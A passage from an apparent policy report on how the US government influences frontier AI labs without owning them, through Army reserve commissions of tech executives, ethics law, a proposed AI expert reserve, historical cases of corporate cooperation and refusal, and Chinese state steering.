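*Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (Breaking Defense, 2025) notes that McGrew was OpenAI's chief research officer only until November 2024. News reports often described the first cohort as executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, which can give the impression that OpenAI sent two people. Palantir sells data and AI software to the military but isn't a frontier lab. By the time of the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*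 (2026), Bosworth was the only member the Army listed as currently working at a frontier lab. Neither cohort included anyone from Anthropic or Google.

The Army credits the first cohort with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, its investments in government-owned arsenals and depots, and its strategies for autonomous systems and defenses against drones. In an interview that DefenseScoop cites in *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the officers had helped the Army place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division. He said they had also looked for ways to shorten munitions production and to adapt self-driving car technology for flying and seagoing robots.

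This work could be valuable, though outsiders can't easily judge how much the executives contributed. It helps the Army with its own problems, and nothing on the Army's list involves learning what an unreleased model can do, protecting a lab's weights or influencing a launch. As far as the public record shows, knowledge has gone from the technology industry to the Army, and the Army hasn't tried to use the officers to direct their companies.

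### What the oath and military law require

The U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Images* shows Sankar and Weil reciting the oath of office at the 2025 ceremony. Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office". Unlike enlisted soldiers, they don't promise in their oath to obey the president and superior officers. Their duty to obey comes from military law.

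That law, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, applies to a reservist only part of the time. GovInfo's *Art. 2. Persons subject to this chapter* covers people ordered to duty or training from the date they must obey the order. The code also applies during shorter training sessions that don't count as active duty. The Army can call a reservist back for a court-martial, but only for an offense committed on active duty or during such training, according to Civic Source's *10 U.S.C. § 802*. A member of Detachment 201 who serves the minimum hours is therefore outside military law for most of the year, including on ordinary working days at the company.

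An order must also concern military duty. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out how the armed forces apply the code, an order may not interfere with someone's private rights or personal affairs without a valid military purpose. A colonel can order an officer in the unit to write a report on drone software or attend a meeting at a base, but cannot lawfully order that officer to sell shares in a company for the colonel's benefit.

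The Army's strongest power over these executives is probably its ability to call them up. The law describes reservists as people available for active duty in a war or national emergency, or whenever else national security requires it (OpenJurist's *Title 10*). Miller called the new officers "deployable assets". In a war with China, for example, the Army might be able to take a chief technology officer from a company for months to work on military networks. The Army would gain an expert, but the company would keep its models and appoint a replacement.

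### An order to delay a model

Suppose a frontier lab's chief product officer is also a lieutenant colonel in Detachment 201. Two weeks before the lab is due to launch a new model, a general who fears the model will help foreign hackers orders the executive to delay the launch by three months.

If the officer is at the lab and off military duty, military law generally doesn't apply, and the officer can refuse the order without committing an offense. The general could repeat the order during the officer's next training session. The officer could argue that scheduling a company's products has nothing to do with military duty, and the general would reply that keeping a dangerous tool from an enemy is an obvious military purpose. If the Army prosecuted the officer for disobedience, a military judge would have to decide whether the order was lawful. The general would have a weak case, because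 the government restricts companies' products through laws and regulations, and a personal order to an employee would bypass them.

Now suppose the officer obeys anyway and cancels the launch. The officer controls the schedule only because the chief executive has delegated it. The chief executive can restore the original date that afternoon, put a different manager in charge, and dismiss the officer for acting against the company's interests. Neither the chief executive nor the directors took the oath, so the general can't give them orders. Even if the officer were the chief executive, the board could reverse the decision or appoint a new chief executive. The Army might be able to punish the officer, but it would have no claim against the company.

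Ethics law is a further obstacle, because the rules that stop an executive from using Army rank to help a company also prevent the Army from controlling the company through that executive. A government employee, including a reservist on duty, generally may not take part in an official matter that affects their employer's finances. Delaying a model could cost the lab a great deal of money, so an executive who carried out the general's order would probably break a criminal statute.

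The general can still make a request, and the officer may take it seriously, partly because they have worked together and someone who volunteers for the Army presumably cares about national defense. But the general can only persuade, as a former general on the board could. Bosworth wrote that he had accepted his commission "in a personal capacity", which describes the legal position well.

The Army also has little to threaten these officers with. Military.com estimated the pay at roughly $10,000 a year, which Sankar promised to donate to a charity for soldiers. He had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before. Losing the commission might embarrass someone like him, but the financial loss would be tiny compared with losing his job at Palantir.

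### Conflict-of-interest rules

Section 202 of title 18, the federal criminal code, classes a reserve officer as a special government employee while the officer is on active duty solely for training, or when the military has called the officer up involuntarily. This category is mainly for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. A reserve officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty counts as a regular officer of the United States under the main conflict-of-interest laws.

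Another section of the law generally forbids federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work, but it exempts special government employees. An executive who does a few weeks of reserve training can therefore stay on a company's payroll without having to prove that none of the salary is for the Army work.

Section 208, which applies to both categories, makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which the official, a spouse or minor child, or an outside employer has a financial interest. Giving advice can break the rule, even if someone else makes the final decision. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024) says that special government employees must disqualify themselves in such cases and should notify their supervisor. There are exemptions, and an agency can grant a waiver.

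The rule's scope depends on what counts as a particular matter. A contract between the Army and Palantir plainly counts, and a policy aimed at one identifiable industry can too, such as a rule about which AI models the Army may buy. A broad policy that affects many different groups generally doesn't. For example, Sankar could probably advise the Army on how to recruit software engineers, but shouldn't advise it on whether to replace Palantir's software.

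In practice the Army seems to have drawn the line there. Miller said it had put "very tight guardrails" on the executives. As an example, he said that Sankar couldn't work on AI programs in his reserve role but had been very helpful in managing the Army's talent. These limits protect competition, but they also restrict executives' advice most on the products they know best among those the Army wants to buy, so the Army can't consult the chief technology officer of an AI company about AI programs.

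The Army's other procedures are fairly standard for part-time officials. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesperson, told DefenseScoop that members must file a confidential financial disclosure, take ethics training each year, and withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests. Lawyers review each task, and the members may not help select vendors. In June 2026 the Army hadn't assigned the second cohort to projects because it was still reviewing their disclosures. That review is a good sign, but because the disclosures are confidential, the public has to trust the Army's lawyers to spot a conflict.

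### The critics and the Army's reply

In late June 2025 Military.com reported on conversations with nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, defense analysts and congressional aides, who strongly supported bringing technical experts into uniform. Katherine Kuzminski, a military personnel specialist at the Center for a New American Security, thought the country would need more such people in an Indo-Pacific war, including logistics experts from companies like UPS and FedEx. But nearly all the sources criticized how the Army had introduced the unit.

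Several officials worried that any later contract with one of the companies would look like favoritism and might damage the Pentagon's relations with that company's competitors. The timing didn't help, because just before Bosworth took the oath, Meta had announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril to pursue military contracts, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. An anonymous national-security adviser in Congress was uneasy that nobody could easily see what rich executives would gain from joining.

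The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, formally asked the Pentagon's inspector general on July 1, 2025, to investigate the four appointments, MeriTalk reported. The group feared that the appointees might use their positions or nonpublic government information to benefit their employers. It compared the arrangement to giving a fox the keys to the henhouse, because people who profit from the military's adoption of AI would be advising on it.

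The Army replied that the executives don't make acquisition decisions and that it wants competition between companies. It said in 2026 that recusal is mandatory, while Military.com's headline said the executives wouldn't recuse themselves from business with the Defense Department. Both can be true, because an executive must stay out of a matter while acting for the Army but may still work on it for the company. Federal law also lets a special government employee who has served no more than 60 days in the past year represent the company to the government, as long as the employee hasn't worked on the same matter for the government. An executive who serves fourteen days a year could therefore meet the Army's recusal rules and still try to sell to the Army on the company's behalf.

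The inspector general could check whether a member had broken section 208, but it would be much harder to measure what a company gains when one of its executives spends time with senior officers, learns how they think about a problem and becomes someone they like. Military.com's sources expected the role to bring more contacts inside the Pentagon. A company that knows which problems worry the generals can design a better product or sales pitch without anyone leaking a secret or discussing a contract.

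The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* argues that the burden of proof is on the Army, since Palantir supplies the Pentagon's main AI platform. Palantir also won an $823 million Army contract, and Sankar reportedly holds stock and options worth more than $200 million. This standard is reasonable because the Army chose to create the unit. The critics haven't shown that any member steered a contract, but the Army could answer them better by publishing which officer worked on which project and who approved it.

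### Executives in the world wars

When the first cohort joined, the Army's spokesman Colonel Dave Butler told Breaking Defense there was "plenty of precedent", except that the country used to bring in such people during wars and was now doing so beforehand. There are precedents, but the wartime executives worked for a government with far more control over industry.

In both world wars, business leaders went to Washington to help run war production. Many were called dollar-a-year men because the government paid them a token dollar, which helped it comply with a law against accepting free labor. Their companies often kept paying their salaries. Unlike the members of Detachment 201, they generally worked full-time, and some helped decide which factories would get scarce materials.

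Bernard Baruch, a financier, led the War Industries Board in 1918. By his own later account, when carmakers refused to cut production to save steel, he picked up the telephone in front of them and began arranging to stop their rail transport, coal and steel, and they gave in. His knowledge of business probably helped him choose the threat, but the threat worked because the government could control the railroads and the coal.

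The closest precedent for commissioning an executive is William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors in 1940 to help organize defense production for President Roosevelt. In January 1942, after Roosevelt put Donald Nelson in charge of a new War Production Board, the Army made Knudsen a lieutenant general, four grades above a lieutenant colonel. He spent most of the war working on production for the War Department and visiting factories to solve their problems.

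Knudsen's rank didn't give him command over General Motors, which he no longer ran. The carmakers switched to tanks and aircraft engines because the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and paid for military equipment instead. The government could also require companies to fill military orders first, and a 1940 law allowed the president to take over a plant that refused such orders. Knudsen was a very useful complement to these formal controls because he found out why factories were behind schedule and what they needed.

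A Senate committee led by Harry Truman also criticized the arrangement in January 1942, arguing that dollar-a-year men couldn't be expected to forget their companies' interests. Nelson replied that he needed their expertise and that many of them couldn't afford to live on a government salary. Truman let him continue. Nelson's argument was persuasive a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, when the alternative might have been a shortage of aircraft. The Army has a weaker case for accepting the same conflict of interest in return for fourteen days of advice a year.

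### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The federal government has begun planning a larger pool of outside AI experts, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, who would help federal agencies with national-security problems "as needed". In Section 5(b) of NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the White House told the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. The director had 120 days, until October 3, to begin, working with the Department of Homeland Security and consulting the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

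The White House's *Fact Sheet* refers to "establishing" the reserve, which makes it sound further along than the memorandum requires, since OPM could meet the deadline by starting to plan. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, more accurately says that the memorandum proposes to create the reserve. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report that the reserve had opened for applications or recruited anyone. The memorandum leaves the reserve's size, pay, legal basis and admission rules undecided.

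LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps whose members would be cleared in advance. The government can already borrow people from universities and other organizations, or hire outside experts and consultants for short periods, but LawAI finds that these methods would bring in too few people, too slowly, in an AI emergency. NSPM-11 doesn't specify whether members of its own reserve would be cleared in advance. If OPM started clearances only once an emergency began, reservists might not be able to read the evidence before the emergency ended.

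Detachment 201, an Army unit, recruits executives with at least ten years of experience to advise generals on modernization. A standing reserve could instead recruit the engineers who test models for dangerous abilities, as well as academics and former lab employees. It could also serve agencies that have no connection with the Army. If its members were civilians, they wouldn't be subject to military orders, but the government would lose very little, since military orders don't give it control of a lab.

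A reserve of 200 experts would help the government judge when to use its formal powers better than a few commissions can. If a lab discovered that its new model could break into hospital networks, and officials had to know by the next morning whether to restrict it, Detachment 201 might provide one or two people with relevant knowledge. They would probably have to withdraw if the decision affected their companies. The larger reserve could include several experts who had studied similar models and had no financial interest in the outcome. They could tell officials whether the lab's explanation was right before the officials decided whether to use an export control or some other legal power.

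Building such a reserve would be difficult. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and warns about slow clearances, disputes over intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay. For example, a researcher might recognize a dangerous technique only because an employer uses it, and explaining this to the government could reveal a trade secret. Labs might also refuse to release employees during a crisis, when the labs would need them most. Federal law protects the civilian jobs of military reservists, and Congress extended similar protection to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's reserve disaster workers in 2022. Members of a civilian AI reserve might need a separate law to protect their jobs.

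Section 208 would be an obstacle here too. The people who best understand a lab's model work at that lab and have an obvious conflict of interest. Experts from a rival lab may know almost as much, but their employer could profit if the government delayed the model. Officials could grant waivers in an emergency, but they would risk relying on biased advice about a decision worth billions of dollars. Academics and former lab employees would often have fewer conflicts, but some former employees still own shares, and either group's knowledge of the newest models can go out of date within months.

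## Earlier and foreign cases of steering without ownership

The US government's ties to frontier labs are too new to show how they hold up over decades. But officials have asked private companies for help with secret work since the 1940s, and some have refused. These cases help test whether informal ties give a government what it wants, and whether they still do when a company objects. China is a useful comparison because its officials steer technology companies that the state mostly doesn't own.

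### Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the US military access to all international telegrams. That access was due to end with the war in August 1945, but the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages. It had no legal power to make the telegraph companies help, and the Communications Act of 1934 generally barred them from disclosing telegrams to outsiders.

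The Army therefore sent two representatives to New York to ask. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, obtained the Army's account of the visit. An official at the telegraph company ITT "very definitely and finally refused". The two men then went to Western Union, where a vice president agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. On August 21 they returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company wouldn't want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed to cooperate, provided the attorney general found the program lawful. The president of a third company, RCA, was also willing but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

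ITT's change of mind is good evidence that persuasion can still work after a company refuses. ITT refused outright but gave in within days, and the Army's account mentions no threat. However, ITT had little to lose by cooperating, because it would lose no customers as long as the program stayed secret, and its competitors were taking the same risk.

The main risk to the companies was legal. Their lawyers all advised against taking part, but the executives were apparently willing to ignore that advice if the attorney general would protect the companies from the consequences. The committee found no proof that he ever promised this. ITT and Western Union still began handing over telegrams around the start of September, and RCA had joined them by October 9.

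The companies were still worried, and in 1947 they asked for assurances from the president, the attorney general and the secretary of defense. Defense Secretary James Forrestal met ITT and RCA that December and said he was speaking for President Truman. He told them that their help was essential and that they wouldn't face federal prosecution, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. The following June, his office tried to get Congress to change the Communications Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department didn't want an open debate on the Senate floor. The bill apparently went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949.

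SHAMROCK therefore depended on a formal power, the government's authority to decide whom to prosecute. In the shadow of hierarchy, companies cooperate because they fear a new law, but the telegraph companies feared an existing one. They asked for protection from it before they began to help, and from 1947 officials reassured them by promising not to enforce it.

The NSA took over the program when Truman created the agency in 1952. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. Once RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search the tapes electronically for Americans on its "watch lists", which came to include antiwar protesters. The companies apparently never learned of this change. They assumed that the agency took only foreign messages, and none of their officials could remember asking whether it did.

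SHAMROCK outlasted nearly everyone who had set it up, although ties through individuals usually weaken as people leave their jobs. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, sometimes heard nothing about it for years, according to *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, a memoir by Snider, the Senate lawyer who investigated the program. Couriers collected the tapes, and mid-level managers at the companies assumed that someone senior had approved the arrangement.

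The program was also easy to end. Western Union International, which had taken over its parent company's part in it, stopped supplying messages in 1972 after its officials discovered what was happening. The committee's report describes no attempt by the NSA to make the company resume. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger closed the program in May 1975. The NSA said the program no longer produced much valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown.

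The old assurances gave the companies little protection. The committee published their names over President Ford's objection, and people who believed the program had violated their rights sued them. Snider had recommended keeping the names secret, partly because exposure might discourage other companies from helping. He later concluded that companies had continued to work with the intelligence agencies, but with more lawyers involved and with written agreements signed by the responsible officials.

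### AT&T and the Sandia laboratory

In 1949 the U.S. government wanted AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, to manage Sandia, the Albuquerque branch of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Sandia assembled bombs and made components for them. The University of California, which ran both sites, didn't think a university should make weapons in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission thought Sandia needed people who knew how to run a factory.

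On May 13, Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T already had personal ties to the program. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) reports that a senior executive at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had studied Sandia's management for the commission, and that the president of Bell Labs sat on the commission's advisory committee.

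Wilson was willing to take the job but worried about an antitrust suit. In January the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing company, and the commission wanted AT&T precisely because it combined manufacturing with research. The commission's lawyers checked with the Justice Department, which had no antitrust objection to the contract. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, then discussed Wilson's concern with Truman. In a memo for his files, Wilson recorded that Lilienthal had hinted that the department had no plans to press the suit. Wilson accepted the job on July 1.

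AT&T insisted on taking no profit or fee. A general on the commission's staff had wanted to pay a fee so that the commission could make AT&T "pay for blunders". The commission gave up that source of pressure but kept many others. The government owned Sandia's buildings and equipment and paid its bills. It also controlled security, could demand any records and decided what happened to patents. Sandia Corporation, the subsidiary that Western Electric created to run the laboratory, had assets of $1,000. When it took over in November, only 14 of the laboratory's 1,742 employees came from AT&T's companies.

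The government owned the Sandia laboratory, and a private company managed it. Sandia is sometimes an appealing model for AI because the company served the state well for decades after a polite letter from the president. But the modern equivalent would be for Washington to build its own frontier lab and ask Google to run it.

The difference mattered when AT&T wanted to leave. In 1992 it decided to give up Sandia when its contract expired the following year, a decision that a vice president at the laboratory called "clearly a surprise" in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*. Martin Marietta, a defense company, took over in 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary followed in 2017, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019). The government could change managers without losing the laboratory. A frontier lab that ended its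 work with the government would keep its models, its computers and probably most of its staff.

AT&T also benefited from being useful. The Justice Department refused the company's request to postpone the antitrust case, but the case made little progress until 1951. The Defense Department later took AT&T's side, as History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry, also recounts. In a 1953 letter that AT&T had drafted, the defense secretary urged the attorney general to end the case without separating Western Electric from AT&T. The 1956 settlement restricted AT&T's business but let it keep Western Electric.

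Furman, whose history Sandia published, doubts that AT&T took the job mainly to help itself in court, and points to the company's long record of public service. AT&T may have had both motives. Either way, the government needed AT&T for defense, and the company had gained an ally in one part of the government in its dispute with another.

### AT&T and the NSA after 2001

AT&T's later cooperation with the NSA shows how much a willing company can provide. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* reprints a 2015 ProPublica and New York Times investigation based on documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The documents use code names, but the reporters used technical details to match one program, Fairview, to AT&T, and several former intelligence officials confirmed the match.

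In October 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally required. Congress had passed that law in 1978, after the Church Committee's revelations. AT&T began handing over emails and phone calls within days. A second company, apparently MCI, did the same in February 2002.

AT&T also went further than its competitors when cooperation was voluntary. American wiretapping law didn't cover emails between foreigners abroad that passed through the United States, so companies could choose to supply them. AT&T supplied them for years before Verizon started in March 2013. By then the NSA was processing 60 million such emails a day from the program. One document reminded NSA staff to be polite at AT&T's buildings because "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship".

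So a good relationship can bring the government more information, and sooner, than it gets from a less willing company. But the NSA also used money and legal power. It spent $188.9 million on Fairview in 2011, and it collected domestic phone records through court orders under a provision of the Patriot Act. Verizon challenged one of these orders in 2014 and lost. The NSA could rely on goodwill for foreign emails and compel companies to provide many of the domestic records.

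The White House's goodwill also couldn't protect AT&T from lawsuits by its customers. They sued after The New York Times revealed the warrantless program in 2005, and a former AT&T technician described a secret room in San Francisco where the NSA had installed equipment. Congress had to change the law to end the lawsuits.

The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 gave the companies retroactive immunity. The attorney general could certify that a company had helped with a counterterrorism program the president authorized after the September 11 attacks, and that the company had received a written request describing the program as lawful. The judge then had to dismiss the case unless the certification lacked substantial evidence. A federal judge dismissed the suits against the companies in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

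Immunity rewarded companies for getting the request in writing, which the telegraph companies had failed to do. It also removed a legal risk that might have made AT&T refuse next time. A frontier lab that gave the government secret access to customers' conversations with its models could face similar lawsuits, and no former official on its board could promise that Congress would grant it immunity.

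### Qwest's refusal

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, had ties that should have made him receptive to the NSA. He held a security clearance and sat on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of executives who advise the president. In February 2001 he met with the NSA to discuss Groundbreaker, a project to modernize the agency's computer systems.

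NSA officials made another proposal at the same meeting. *Qwest Another Political Prosecution* (Harper's, 2007) quotes a New York Times article on the court papers, which were too heavily censored to reveal the proposal. James Payne, who managed Qwest's government relations and attended the meeting, told the FBI in 2006 that Nacchio had treated the proposal as a legal issue and that the NSA pressed its request for months.

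The refusal is fairly well supported. In *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a blog post examining the filings, emptywheel notes that prosecutors didn't dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's top lawyer considered illegal. It is much less clear whether the NSA punished the company. Nakashima and Eggen reported in *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* that Nacchio alleged the government withdrew a $200 million contract because of his refusal.

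Nacchio had a strong reason to make this claim. A jury had convicted him in April 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading, and part of his defense was that he had expected Qwest to win secret government work when he sold his shares. Emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) reports that the trial judge didn't let him present the classified part of that argument to the jury and apparently considered it irrelevant. The court therefore never decided whether the retaliation had happened.

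Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that documents a court unsealed that October refuted Nacchio's claim about lost contracts. Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group of companies that won Groundbreaker in July 2001. The documents don't quite settle the matter, because Qwest may have hoped for a larger role and Nacchio's complaint may also have concerned other secret work. Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records* cites a USA Today report that the NSA had warned Qwest that withholding phone records could hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. That would be evidence that the NSA made a threat, but not that it carried it out.

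Whichever account is right, Nacchio's clearance and committee seat did not get him to agree. If the NSA took away contracts, it was using its formal power as a customer. If it didn't, a well-connected executive refused a request for months and his company was not punished. Either way, the NSA could still get much of what it wanted from AT&T.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon hired Google to help with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. Few companies had better contacts there. Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts who advised the secretary of defense, and a Google vice president, Milo Medin, was also a member. When the contract became public in March 2018, Schmidt had just stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but was still a director.

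Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Managers had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed they expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. In June the head of Google's cloud business announced that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

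Schmidt's ties may have helped the Pentagon and Google understand each other, but they couldn't keep Google in Project Maven. He didn't manage Google's engineers, who could easily find jobs elsewhere. Losing them would have hurt Google far more than losing the contract. The Pentagon didn't publicly try to force Google to stay. It used other companies instead, including Palantir, which later became the main supplier of Maven's software.

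Google has since reversed its position. In 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. In 2024 it fired about 50 workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That July it received a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, and in 2026 it took on more Pentagon work.

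Google's return to military work had several likely causes besides the government's patience, which a defender of informal ties might credit. Military work had become more acceptable in Silicon Valley after Russia invaded Ukraine, Google's competitors were taking defense contracts, and its managers had become less tolerant of protest. Google also took about seven years to drop its pledges, and a government that urgently needed a lab's help couldn't wait that long.

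### State steering in China

China's government has much closer ties to its technology companies. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to how much control the Chinese state has over a company. Large companies, both private and state-owned, received subsidies, had protected market positions and close links to officials, and carried out government policies. The state often had less control over the companies it owned than its shareholding suggested, because their managers could be powerful politicians with their own interests, but it had more control over private companies than their shareholder registers suggested. This is why private ownership did little to reassure Western governments about Huawei.

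Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies belonged, or had belonged, to political bodies such as people's congresses. This is weaker evidence that personal ties can replace ownership than it first appears, because Milhaupt and Zheng saw these links as a way for companies to win favors as well as for officials to win obedience. The ties also work alongside legal and political powers that an American official doesn't have.

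The Chinese Communist Party has organizations inside many private companies. Party rules require one wherever at least three members work, and company law requires companies to provide the conditions these organizations need. Some mostly arrange study sessions and social events, while managers consult others on important decisions. The organizations give the party a source of information inside the company and a way to pass on what officials want.

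A golden share, like the one Washington holds in U.S. Steel, is a more direct tool. In China it is often a 1% stake. In 2021, an investor linked to China's internet regulator took 1% of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director can't outvote the other two, just as Nakasone can't outvote the rest of OpenAI's board. But OpenAI chose Nakasone, whereas the Chinese state chose its director and can replace them. The other directors also know that the regulator can shut down the company's apps. Such a share is therefore a form of formal control, even though the state owns very little of the company.

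Administrative guidance looks most like an informal tie. Officials call in a company's managers, explain their concerns and recommend a change without issuing an order. In 2021, Chinese regulators reportedly suggested that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its listing in New York until it had reviewed the security of its data. Didi went ahead at the end of June and raised $4.4 billion. Within days, the internet regulator opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company later left the New York Stock Exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

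In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Officials summoned him in early November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. After cases like these, companies have good reason to treat officials' suggestions as orders.

The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it makes nationalization less necessary for Beijing. Officials can use cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement and access to computing power to influence a lab. If a lab resisted, they would probably tighten its license, restrict its computing power or give it direct instructions before seizing it. Because these measures are coercive, China supports the claim that a state can do without ownership, but not that it can do without coercion.

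Even these powers have limits, and a government with more power over companies doesn't necessarily use it to get more military help from them. The Cairo Review points out that Chinese labs need talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and that a lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats might lose its best researchers. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, although American labs are.

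### What happened after a company refused

The companies that said no, or that stopped cooperating, had very different experiences:

| Company | What cooperation would cost it | What the government could fall back on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITT, 1945 | Legal risk, but no lost business while the program stayed secret | Other telegraph companies; its discretion over prosecutions | ITT changed its mind within days |
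| Western Union International, 1972 | Legal risk and possible exposure | Messages from RCA and ITT | The company stopped helping |
| AT&T at Sandia, 1992 | Managers' time, for no profit | Ownership of the laboratory | The government hired another manager |
| Qwest, 2001 | Legal risk | Other telephone companies; its power as a customer | Nacchio kept refusing, by his account |
| Google, 2018 | Valuable employees | Other contractors | Google let the contract expire |
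| Didi, 2021 | Delay to a $4.4 billion share sale | Investigations, app removal and fines | The government punished the company |

ITT was the only company where persuasion quickly reversed a refusal. The request was secret and easy to meet, and the company hoped for protection from legal consequences. This fits the earlier calculation, in which goodwill is enough for small requests. It also suggests that informal ties could work well for requests such as early access to a lab's models, which places little burden on the lab if the government keeps the results confidential.

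American officials could usually accept a refusal because they had an alternative. When Google left Maven, the Pentagon could buy software from Palantir. Frontier labs also compete for military contracts, so the government may be able to replace a lab that refuses one if another lab's model is good enough.

But finding a more cooperative lab doesn't help when officials want a lab to hold something back. If one lab is about to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the government needs that lab to stop. Of these companies, only Didi was asked to give up a major commercial opportunity, and it ignored the suggestion even though it knew how powerful the Chinese government was.

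### The cases nobody recorded

Most of the American cases became public because something went wrong. A Senate investigation exposed SHAMROCK, Snowden leaked the documents about AT&T and the NSA, a criminal trial revealed Qwest's refusal, and Google's employees protested. Sandia was an exception, because the Atomic Energy Commission itself announced the plan in July 1949. When a company quietly agrees to do an official a favor, there may be no document for historians to find.

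SHAMROCK could easily have remained one of those cases. When the Church Committee (1975) first described the program in public, it said the companies had decided at the outset that they didn't want to keep any documents. The investigation began to make progress only when the committee received a CIA report that briefly mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. A junior NSA employee's file on the program didn't reach the committee until March 1976, months after its public statement. Without that file, nobody outside the government would have known that ITT had at first refused.

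The known cases may therefore make informal ties look weaker than they are. Nacchio refused and ended up in court, but many other executives could have agreed in private. Public cases are also more likely to involve legally doubtful requests, which companies have the most reason to refuse. A former official who persuades a lab to improve its security probably won't cause a scandal.

The missing cases could also make informal ties look less effective. An executive may decline a request, and the official may let it drop without telling anyone. Some quiet cooperation may also take so little effort that the company would have done the same for a stranger. Counting the known successes and failures therefore can't show how often informal ties work.

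The way officials responded to a refusal still shows which powers they had and were willing to use. For frontier labs, an agency could keep a better record by logging each significant request, the reason for it, the lab's answer and what officials did next, and could give the log to the intelligence committees of Congress. Some of it would have to stay secret, but the committees could count the requests that labs refused as well as those they granted.

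## The conflicts of 2026 as a test

In 2026 the US government made two kinds of burdensome requests of frontier labs. The Pentagon wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose, and the administration wanted a say over when new models went on sale. Anthropic's lawsuits put emails, memos and an account of the decisive meeting on the public record, whereas Qwest's refusal in 2001 left only heavily redacted court papers.

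### Anthropic before the dispute

Few AI companies had done more than Anthropic to earn the Pentagon's trust. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. That July it awarded Anthropic the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

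Anthropic announced its advisory council of former officials in the same month. It was the only one of the Pentagon's first generative-AI suppliers whose models were used in classified work, through a partnership with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

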